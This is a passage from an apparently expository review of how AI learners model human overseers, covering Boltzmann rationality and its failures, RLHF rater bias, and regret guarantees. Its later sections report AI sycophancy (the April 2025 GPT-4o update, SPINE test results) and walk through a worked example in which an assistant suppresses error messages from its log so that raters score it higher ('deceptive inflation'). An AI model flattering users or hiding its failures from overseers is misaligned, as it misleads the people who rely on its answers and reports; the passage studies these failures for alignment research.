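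The model became the default largely because it is convenient. It gives every trajectory some probability, so one mistake by the person never makes the data impossible under the model. It is also easy to fit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner compares how much of each feature appears in the person's trajectories with how much the model predicts. If drivers spend 60% of their distance on motorways and the model predicts 40%, the learner raises the weight on motorways a little and checks again. With two options, as in the comparisons used to train chatbots, fitting the model reduces to logistic regression, a very common statistical method, as Liu and colleagues point out.

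Hong and colleagues add that the maximum-entropy method works better in large problems than Bayesian methods, which must track a probability for every reward function. The main alternative to assuming a formula is to train a program to imitate people, which takes a lot of data from the same environment. None of these advantages is evidence that people's choices follow the formula.

### The red bus and the blue bus

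Economists call Luce's condition the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose a commuter takes her car half the time and a red bus the other half. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's condition keeps the ratio between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so the formula gives each of the three options a third of her trips. It seems far more plausible that she would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a similar objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

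The derivation of Boltzmann rationality from random noise assumes that the noise for each option is independent of the noise for the others. This assumption fails when a commuter can choose between two buses, because feeling like taking the bus today makes both more appealing.

A learner that relies on the formula will infer a false preference because of this mistake. Suppose Nadia likes soup and salad equally and has each on half of all days. The canteen starts serving the same soup in bowls of three colours. She still has salad half the time, so she takes each colour of bowl a sixth of the time. An assistant that treats these as four separate dishes, with $\beta = 1$, concludes that salad is worth $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) more than soup. With ten colours, it would infer a difference of about 2.3, though her tastes haven't changed.

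Bobu, Scobee and colleagues argue in *LESS is More* (2020) that robots face this problem all the time, because almost any movement has a continuum of others nearly identical to it. Some regions of the space of movements are also more crowded than others. The Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where there are many good alternatives, and too much from a demonstration with few alternatives.

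Their model, LESS, divides each option's weight by the number of options like it:

$$P(o) \propto \frac{\exp(r(o))}{\sum_{o'} s(o, o')}$$

Here $s(o, o')$ measures how similar two options are. If it is 1 for identical options and 0 for completely different ones, the car's weight is divided by 1 and each bus's weight by 2, which gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. For movements, similarity decreases smoothly as their features grow further apart.

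Bobu and colleagues tested LESS on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Each person chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could pass it on the left or take an equally short path on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact 41% did, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

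The study is small, though, and both predictions treat the first group's 47.5% as exact when it comes from only 40 people. The data don't rule out that 60% of people would choose the left path when there is one on each side. The Boltzmann model would then predict 33% for the second group, and the result would no longer clearly contradict the model. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

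Whether LESS helps a robot infer rewards depends on whether people choose as it assumes. In simulations, LESS inferred the reward better when the simulated person chose according to LESS, and the Boltzmann model did better when the person followed the Boltzmann formula. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. These people's true reward functions were unknown, so they tested whether the learner reached similar conclusions when it compared a demonstration with different random samples of possible movements. On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when the samples had up to 100 movements, and there was no difference at 300 or more. When the learner pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. Consistency is a weak test, since a learner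 that ignored the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent.

### People repeat themselves

The Boltzmann formula treats each choice as an independent random draw. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. If the learner already knows that the person wants to get to work quickly, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because past choices don't affect its predictions once the goal is known.

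Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person picks a whole policy, with probability

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can be expected to collect. The person then keeps to that policy, so seeing what they do in one situation helps to predict what they will do when it comes up again, and also in similar situations.

Habit affects what an assistant can infer about a person's values, as well as how well it predicts their behaviour. Suppose two corridors lead to the canteen, and the assistant considers two equally likely hypotheses: that Nadia values the quiet corridor 1 more than the short one, or 1 less. She takes the quiet corridor ten days in a row. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, each day multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by $e$, so after ten days they are about 22,000 to one. But if she chose the corridor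 once, on her first day, and has taken it out of habit ever since, the ten days amount to a single choice, and the odds should be only about 2.7 to one.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the Boltzmann model and the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people's games, even though it had seen no human play except the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes.

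That makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it probably is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, and a model of purposeful players doesn't predict so much standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the other two. They also used the noisiest setting at which a simulated player could still get more than a negligible score, rather than fitting $\beta$ to the players. A fitted $\beta$ should do at least about as well as guessing, since $\beta = 0$ is close to guessing.

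Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner can find the best policy for anyone who takes the best action most often in each situation, even if the model describes that person's behaviour poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they conclude that it will be impossible to infer the right reward from behaviour if the Boltzmann model can't explain that behaviour when the reward is known. But their worry is justified for a person who habitually takes the worse route. Such a person doesn't meet Skalse and Abate's condition, and Laidlaw and Dragan built their policy model to capture this kind of behaviour. They did not test whether their model infers rewards better.

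### Choices with uncertain outcomes

Given a choice between \$100 for certain and an 80% chance of \$130, people tend to take the \$100. The gamble is worth \$104 on average, so if value is measured in expected dollars, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will take it more than half the time for any $\beta$ above zero. Even its best fit, $\beta = 0$, predicts an even split.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replace the expected reward in the formula with a value from *cumulative prospect theory*, a model that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed. It bends both rewards and probabilities. Losses can count for more than gains of the same size, and a probability $p$ becomes

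$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

For $\gamma$ below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should. With $\gamma = 0.69$, a 5% chance counts as about 11%.

In their first study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost \$500, and stopping would make them late and cost them a smaller fine. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the better choice. When the chance was only 5%, the ticket cost \$25 on average and accelerating was better, but most people still stopped. A Boltzmann learner that watched them would infer that they minded the ticket more than its price suggests, or minded being late less than they did. When the expected rewards were far apart, people made the better choice 93% of the time.

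The prospect-theory model matched these choices much more closely than the Boltzmann model did, and the whole difference came from the cases with a 5% chance of a red light. However, the prospect-theory model has five more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. They acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit.

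Their second study gives better evidence that the extra accuracy is useful. People built a tower of cups with a robot and could choose a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was therefore worth 21 points on average, but most of the 50 online participants chose the stable one. Ten people then built towers with a real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality, it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. When it used prospect theory, the pair finished sooner and the robot's arm moved a shorter distance.

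Much larger experiments confirm that the Boltzmann formula is incomplete, but they cast doubt on prospect theory too. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, each a pair of gambles. They used neural networks to search for the best theory of each type, then tested it on problems that had not been used to fit it. The table shows how often each theory correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

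| Type of theory | How it works | Problems predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | People value each payoff in their own way, weight it by its true probability and choose by the Boltzmann formula | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | People also distort the probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | People switch between two ways of valuing payoffs and two ways of distorting probabilities, depending on both gambles | 84.2% |
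| Unrestricted network | Anything about either gamble can affect the choice | 84.8% |

The first row of the table is Boltzmann rationality with a value function that the network learns. It correctly predicts which gamble most people chose in four out of five problems, and no other theory in the table beats it by as much as four percentage points. This measure is lenient, because a prediction that 51% of people would choose a gamble counts as fully correct even when 90% did.

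The unrestricted network's advantage shows that how attractive a gamble is depends on the other gamble. The Boltzmann formula rules that out, because it gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. Peterson and colleagues' mixture theory also departs from the formula when every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. In that case, the theory assumes that people pick the worse gamble at a fixed rate, regardless of the gambles' values. Under the Boltzmann formula, such mistakes should become rarer as the gap between the values grows.

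The ranking of theories depended on the size of the dataset. When Peterson and colleagues trained on only as much data as earlier experiments had provided, cumulative prospect theory, the version that Kwon and colleagues used, beat the older version of prospect theory. When they trained on all their data, it did slightly worse. Rankings of human models based on a few dozen people and a few problems may therefore change with more data. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained networks on people's choices in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted the choices better than existing theories, and the study found that how people reason depends on the game.

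### Learning from a person and learning from a program

If real people differ from simulated ones, an algorithm that works well on simulated demonstrations may not work well on human ones. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found evidence of this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, for which they trained more than 500,000 agents at Google. In adversarial imitation learning, one network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the learner is rewarded when the network mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's.

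The study compared several formulas for that reward. The formula that worked best with demonstrations from another AI system was different from the one that worked best with demonstrations from people. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, imitating only the situations in the human demonstrations worked better than imitating the actions too. Orsini and colleagues warn that researchers who test only on artificial demonstrations may choose algorithms that do badly with human ones.

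Skalse and Abate cite this study as evidence that human data differ from data generated under the standard assumptions. The study does show a difference, but it doesn't directly test the Boltzmann formula. Its artificial demonstrations came from agents trained to do the tasks well, and only two of the ten tasks used human demonstrations.

### One β for everyone

People are more careful about some choices than others, so Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the situation $s$. This is more realistic, but the learner then knows less about what the person wants.

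Suppose Nadia takes the better of two lunches 73% of the time and the better of two train seats 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is the same for both choices, the assistant can conclude that the difference between the lunches matters to her as much as the difference between the seats. If $\beta$ can vary, she may care much more about the seats but choose them less carefully. The assistant still knows which lunch and which seat she prefers, but not whether to give up the better lunch or the better seat if she can't have both.

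Using a single $\beta$ for a group of people causes a different problem. Suppose half of a group have $\beta = 3$ and the other half choose at random. If one option is worth 1 more than another, 95% of the first half and 50% of the random half pick it, or about 73% overall. This is almost exactly what the formula predicts if everyone has $\beta = 1$. But if the option is worth 3 more, the group picks it 75% of the time, whereas a group with $\beta = 1$ would pick it 95% of the time. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ will conclude from the 75% that the difference is only about 1.1, so it underestimates large differences in value.

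The same thing could happen with the people who rate chatbot answers, whom Liu and colleagues describe as noisy, subjective and different from one another. The Bradley-Terry model, the two-option version of the formula, avoids the bus problem because a rater who sees only two answers can't be distracted by a third. But it predicts exactly how comparisons fit together. If raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time.

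When raters disagree, their combined choices may not fit a Boltzmann model with one score per answer, even if each rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, though every rater has a clear favourite.

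A dataset in which one person compares each pair of answers once can't be used to check whether raters' comparisons fit together as Boltzmann rationality requires. That check needs several people to compare the same answers, and each answer to appear in more than one pair. Peterson and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that the comparisons don't fit together. Their participants also chose between two options at a time, and how much they liked one option depended on the other. But they were choosing between gambles, which are unlike written answers, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for raters.

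### Models trained on millions of choices

Researchers can train a large model to predict what people will do instead of improving the formula. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this in *Centaur* (2024) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2025. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. The tasks included gambling on slot machines with unknown odds, remembering things, and planning several steps ahead. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1, an existing language model, to predict the choices.

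One motive for the project was that most theories of behaviour cover a single area. Prospect theory, for example, does not explain how people learn, plan or explore. In nearly every experiment, the trained model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialised theories did. It also worked on some tasks that differed from those it was trained on.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues accept that the model predicts people's choices well, but they found that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it performs the experiments by itself. In the prediction test, the model is given the person's real earlier choices before it predicts each new one. Someone who has pressed the left button nine times will probably press it again, and a model can learn this without learning why the person does it.

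Wei Liu and Nai Ding made a related criticism in 2025, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose a particular option, and reported that Centaur mostly kept giving the answers people had given to the original task. If so, part of its accuracy comes from regularities in the data that have little to do with how people understand a task. Centaur may still be the best available predictor of choices in experiments like these, but it would be less reliable in new situations, where an assistant most needs a model of its overseer.

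### What a better predictor tells a learner about values

A model that predicts choices better may reveal less about what people value. In Peterson and colleagues' study, the expected-utility theory includes a function that gives the value of each payoff to the person. The mixture theory has two such functions, with no rule for which one an assistant should serve. The unrestricted network, which predicts best, takes two gambles and returns the probability that a person chooses one of them, so it provides no value function. The Centaur model also predicts choices without assigning values to the options.

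Even when a model separates values from errors, the researchers have decided which choices count as errors. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower the suboptimal choice because it is worth 20 points, while the alternative, which collapses four times out of five, is worth 21 on average. But someone who takes the stable tower may think avoiding the likely collapse is well worth a point. Their model attributes the caution to distorted perceptions of rewards and probabilities, but it could equally be part of what the person wants. The distinction didn't matter for their robot, which only had to keep out of the person's way, but it would matter for an assistant that chose the tower for the person.

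Experiments can still help with learning human values if the experimenter sets the payoffs. The researchers then know the reward, at least as far as participants care about earning it, and can see how people fall short of it. Shah and colleagues' more successful method needed thousands of tasks with known rewards. Collections like the one used to train the Centaur model could supply them, since many of the experiments pay people according to their score. A learner trained on these tasks would find out how people go wrong when they pursue points in a short experiment, but it would have to assume that they go wrong in the same way when they choose a job or decide whether to give up smoking.

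## What systems trained on human ratings show

When people rate a chatbot's answers, nobody sets the payoffs, so the developer has no true reward function to compare with the one the reward model learns. Chatbots are still by far the largest trial of an approximate human model, and hundreds of millions of people find them useful. They also tend to agree with users who are wrong, a persistent fault called sycophancy that a mistaken model of the rater would explain.

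### How a shared mistake becomes a habit

The Bradley-Terry model treats a rater as a noisy but unbiased judge. If a rater clicks the wrong answer by accident, other comparisons will outweigh the slip. But a mistake that many raters make in the same direction doesn't average out, so it ends up in the reward model's scores.

Suppose a user asks how the weight sensors at traffic lights work. Most lights detect the metal in cars electromagnetically, so a good answer corrects the premise. But some raters share the user's belief, and raters overall prefer an answer that goes along with it 55% of the time. The reward model then scores such answers $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2, above the corrections. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias.

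The developer then trains the language model on these scores. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty for moving too far from its starting point, training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving the answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this step does to a bias. If the model first gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and $r(y)$ is the answer's score, then ideal training produces

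$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the traffic light example, training multiplies the odds of going along with the user by $e^{0.2k}$. A model that did so in 20% of its answers before training does so in 23% at $k = 1$, 65% at $k = 10$ and 93% at $k = 20$, although the raters' preference was only ever 55 to 45. The bias does much less harm if the model already corrects the premise reliably. Starting from 0.1%, it reaches only 0.7% at $k = 10$.

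Another way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The size of the bias then hardly matters. Suppose 20% of the model's answers agree with a mistaken user, the rest correct them, and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction. The best of ten answers is then a correction only when all ten are, so the user gets an agreeing answer 89% of the time.

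Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect can reverse as the strength of training, $k$, increases. Suppose corrections always score 1, and answers that agree with the user score 0 except for one in a hundred, which is charming enough to score 5. At $k = 1$, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 19%. At $k = 2$, it raises the share to 88%, because it now strongly favors the few charming answers. A developer who tested only $k = 1$ would conclude that training on ratings reduces sycophancy.

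In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this bias predicted the direction in which the language model's behaviour changed. They propose lowering the score of answers that agree with a false belief, and they derive the smallest reduction that stops sycophancy from increasing. This works only if the developer can detect such answers, and it addresses one known bias, much as adding hyperbolic discounting corrected the learner that misread Alice.

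### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also go wrong because they don't see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares options Boltzmann-rationally by their expected value under that belief. The developer wrongly assumes the rater saw everything.

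In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. Suppose the drivers are worth 1 and CUDA another 10, a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The CUDA installation works half the time. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA may mean that it hid a failure, for a total of −5, or that it stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1. The rater thinks these equally likely and so values such a log at the average, −2.

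| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | Real value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Hiding errors is worse than logging them, but it gets the best ratings, because the rater scores a logged failure at −4 and a hidden one at −2. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Training would favour hiding errors unless the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5 in 6.

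If the assistant always installs CUDA and hides errors, a silent log always means a failure, and a rater who knew this would mark the assistant down. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the problem disappears if the rater knows the AI's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. An overseer and an AI trying to predict each other face the same requirement. Real raters usually judge one log at a time, without knowing how often the assistant hides errors.

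The other predicted failure, *overjustification*, is spending effort on looking good. Suppose the assistant has installed the programming language Python, worth 1, and can try to add a package worth 5 more. The installation again works half the time, and a failed attempt subtracts 1. By default the log records only failures. The assistant can switch on a long, detailed log, which subtracts 1 because the rater would rather not read it. Installing with the default log is best, with a real value of 3.0. But if the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that a log with no failures means success, this option looks worth 0.75, and installing with the detailed log gets the best ratings even though its real value is 2.5. If the rater is too trusting and puts that chance at 90%, the assistant gets the best ratings by skipping the package. The rater sees a log with no failures and values the work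 at 5.5, when it is worth 1.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these failures must occur whenever training on ratings produces a policy that isn't the best, provided the best policy doesn't also get the top ratings and each situation always produces the same observation. The gap between how good a policy looks to the rater and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. The top-rated policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is overjustification.

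The theorem describes what unlimited comparisons would favour, but doesn't establish how far a real training run gets towards it. The AI needn't intend anything, because ratings alone favour hiding errors.

Knowing what the rater believes helps, but not always. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these examples. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that used the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two cases, and a reward function that assigns a high value to success with errors suppressed fits them perfectly.

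Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings do determine the values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. An approximate model of the person can then be good enough, as in the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues, though the constant of proportionality may be large.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works. Each feature $f$ has a value $v_f$ to the rater. If an item really has the feature to degree $s_f$, and the rater believes that it has it to degree $b_f$, then

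$$\text{real value} = \sum_f s_f\, v_f \qquad\qquad \text{rating} = \sum_f b_f\, v_f$$

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew these people believed the hand was holding the ball would have attributed their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted.

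In another of their examples, the rater values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. The rater misses the hole in a working program and rates it 2. If they miss every hole, $b_f$ for holes is always zero, and the ratings fit any value for a hole, including a positive one. Now suppose the rater also sees a working program with an obvious hole and rates it −3. A learner with correct information about which hole the rater noticed can calculate that a hole is worth $-3 - 2 = -5$, and that the first program is really worth −3 too. A learner that treats both holes as noticed has two apparently identical programs with ratings of 2 and −3. Its best fit values a hole at −2.5, half the true value.

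The general condition allows the rater to be wrong about individual items, but the combinations of features they believe they have seen must together be varied enough to account for every combination that can really occur.

The learner doesn't need the rater's exact features either. Lang and Forré prove that it can use any model that can represent every pairing of real values and ratings the true model allows, as long as the ratings leave no ambiguity under that model. This gets around the problem that the real person is missing from the hypothesis class, but a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and usually more, so the learner needs more varied ratings. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.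 A designer would also have to show that the system accurately represents what a rater believes, including mistakes nobody has noticed.

### What ratings have achieved

The success of the method counts against these predictions. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations and ratings to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because raters were again the judges, this preference could partly reflect biases the model had absorbed in training. But the trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of that improvement may have come from the demonstrations rather than the ratings.

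A crude model of the rater probably works this well because raters can easily see most of what makes one answer better than another, such as whether it addresses the question, follows the instructions and makes sense. Skalse and Abate's result about people who usually choose the best action is consistent with this. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model. Training on ratings makes people better off when the goal is stable and the learned reward matches real quality, but it can amplify the error when the reward doesn't match.

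This suggests looking for trouble where raters are least reliable, in answers that they can't check or that flatter what they already believe.

### Sycophancy before 2025

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured sycophancy in 2022 by having a simulated user describe their views before asking a question. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language-processing research. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants from several companies. The researchers also examined about 15,000 of the human comparisons that developers use for training, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred.

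In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested something close to Lang and colleagues' prediction, giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training on feedback, the models were no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but they were better at convincing people that their answers were right. The reported rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for the texts and 18% for the programs.

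### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained in early May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

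A thumbs-up is especially risky to treat as an unbiased rating, because the person giving it is the person whose belief the answer confirms or corrects. Testing the update on users couldn't expose the problem, since the test relied on the same people's approval. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, and the diagnosis is the company's own, so the case is weaker evidence of what caused the harm than of the harm itself.

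### Models from 2026

The tendency persists in newer models. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 questions that rest on a false factual premise and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. Another language model then played a user who kept insisting on the premise, with a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. A model failed if it asserted the premise as a general truth, without conditions. The table gives the percentage that had failed by the 5th and 25th turns. The figures for false premises include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model's first answer already missed the correct position.

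| Model | False premise, 5 turns | False premise, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, which may have biased the results in its favour. A human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, and the failure rate was much lower when the arguments came from a prewritten script. The figures therefore measure how well models resist unusual pressure, not how often users encounter sycophancy.

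Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply. Tang and colleagues found that this reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the failures they analysed. In one conversation, about weight sensors under traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left it out. Such a failure can't be due to ignorance and could result from a reward for pleasing the user, though written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model arrives at its reply.

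Developers can reduce the tendency, at least by their own measures. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a 2026 review, cites Anthropic's average sycophancy scores of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for its successor, Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic ran about 4,000 automated investigations of each model.

### Telling a wrong rater model from other causes

When a chatbot agrees with a false claim, a developer can't tell why from the reply alone. The model may have learned to agree because raters preferred it, or it may have learned this elsewhere. Perez and colleagues found similar levels of sycophancy in models not yet trained on ratings, so some of it probably comes from imitating text on the internet. Tang and colleagues compared versions of a small open model, Olmo 3. On the stereotype questions, the version without later training failed 8% of the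 time, and the version trained to follow instructions failed 44% of the time. But the first version often repeated itself, so they don't consider the comparison fair.

Too little data can have the same effect as a biased rater. If raters have no preference between agreement and correction, nearly one in five sets of 100 comparisons will still have at least 55 that favour agreement. The reward model will then contain a gap of at least 0.2, like the one in the traffic light example, and training will enlarge it in the same way. With 10,000 comparisons, chance would almost never produce a 55% majority for agreement.

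Over-optimisation is harder to separate from a wrong rater model, because it can result from one. Suppose the assistant that installs CUDA starts by choosing each of its three plans equally often. The table shows what happens as the developer trains it harder on the rater's feedback.

| Strength of training, $k$ | Average value as it looks to the rater | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.50 |
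| 0.7 | 4.1 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.06 |
| Unlimited | 4.5 | 3.00 |

Training helps at first, mostly because the assistant stops giving up after the drivers. Then it hides errors more often, and real value falls while ratings keep improving. If the developer had modelled what the rater could see and had recovered the real values, harder training would never have lowered the average real value. In this example, even unlimited training on the wrong model leaves the assistant better than it started, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

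The same rise and fall can happen without any human bias. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI showed this in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its comparisons. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, its score kept improving, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Results improved when the trained models were larger or had more comparisons to learn from. So a score that rises and then falls doesn't prove that the model of the rater is wrong.

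A developer has to run experiments to find the cause of an error in the reward model. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind should shrink an error caused by scarce data, but it will only reinforce one caused by a bias that raters share. Giving some raters the full log or the correct facts would show how much their preferences depended on what they had missed. Checking whether the comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry formula wouldn't be enough, because comparisons from raters who consistently prefer responses that agree with them can fit it perfectly.

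Even then, some raters may keep preferring the agreeable answer after learning that it is false. The developer would have to decide whether those raters had made a mistake or wanted the agreement, and the ratings are consistent with either explanation.

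## What can be guaranteed when the overseer is outside the class

Learning theorists have proved several guarantees that a learner will do reasonably well even when the developer can't tell whether the learner's model of the overseer is right. These guarantees differ in what they assume about the overseer. The table lists them, along with one unproved proposal.

| What the designer assumes about the person | What the learner achieves |
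|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly as much reward as the best plan on a fixed list |
| One candidate predicts her closely in every situation | A loss per step that shrinks to a limit set by that candidate's error |
| One candidate is true but leaves part of her behaviour open | Nearly as much reward as an agent that knew this candidate and prepared for the worst |
| One candidate describes her exactly | It rarely does anything she would hardly ever do |
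| She makes costly mistakes less and less often | Nearly as much reward as she gets herself |
| She is good at pursuing some simple goal | It pursues the same goal better than she does (unproved) |

### The distance to the nearest candidate

An *agnostic* guarantee doesn't require the truth to be in the hypothesis class. In one common form, the regret after $T$ steps has two parts:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \text{a part that grows more slowly than } T \;+\; d \times T$$

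Here $d$ is the distance between the real person and the nearest candidate. Suppose $d$ is 0.01 and each step is worth between 0 and 1. Over a million steps, the second part allows a loss of 10,000. If the first part is $\sqrt{T}$, it adds only 1,000. The first part is larger for the first 10,000 steps, and after that more experience hardly improves the guarantee.

The 1% limit applies only to the total loss, so it would allow 10,000 steps on which everything goes wrong. That would matter little for an assistant ordering lunch but a great deal for one moving money.

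Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such results typically need a candidate that is close to the truth in every situation, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in some. For example, a model of Nadia's lunches might be excellent on working days but useless when she is ill.

Another kind of agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the person and compares the learner with the best plan on a fixed list. This guarantee weakens as the list gets longer. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) discusses this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Regret, the learner's shortfall against the best plan, grows with the square root of the number of plans. If the right plan depends on 20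 yes-or-no facts about Nadia, the list has about a million entries. Over a million steps, the limit on regret is roughly $\sqrt{10^6 \times 10^6}$, or a million, which is the most the learner could lose.

This comparison also treats the person's reactions as fixed. Suppose the assistant that books Nadia's flights has proposed so many needless refundable tickets that she now refuses them all. The best plan is now to propose nothing, so an assistant that stays silent has no regret from then on. But an assistant that had proposed tickets only after strike notices would have kept her trust.

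### Hypotheses that leave part of the person open

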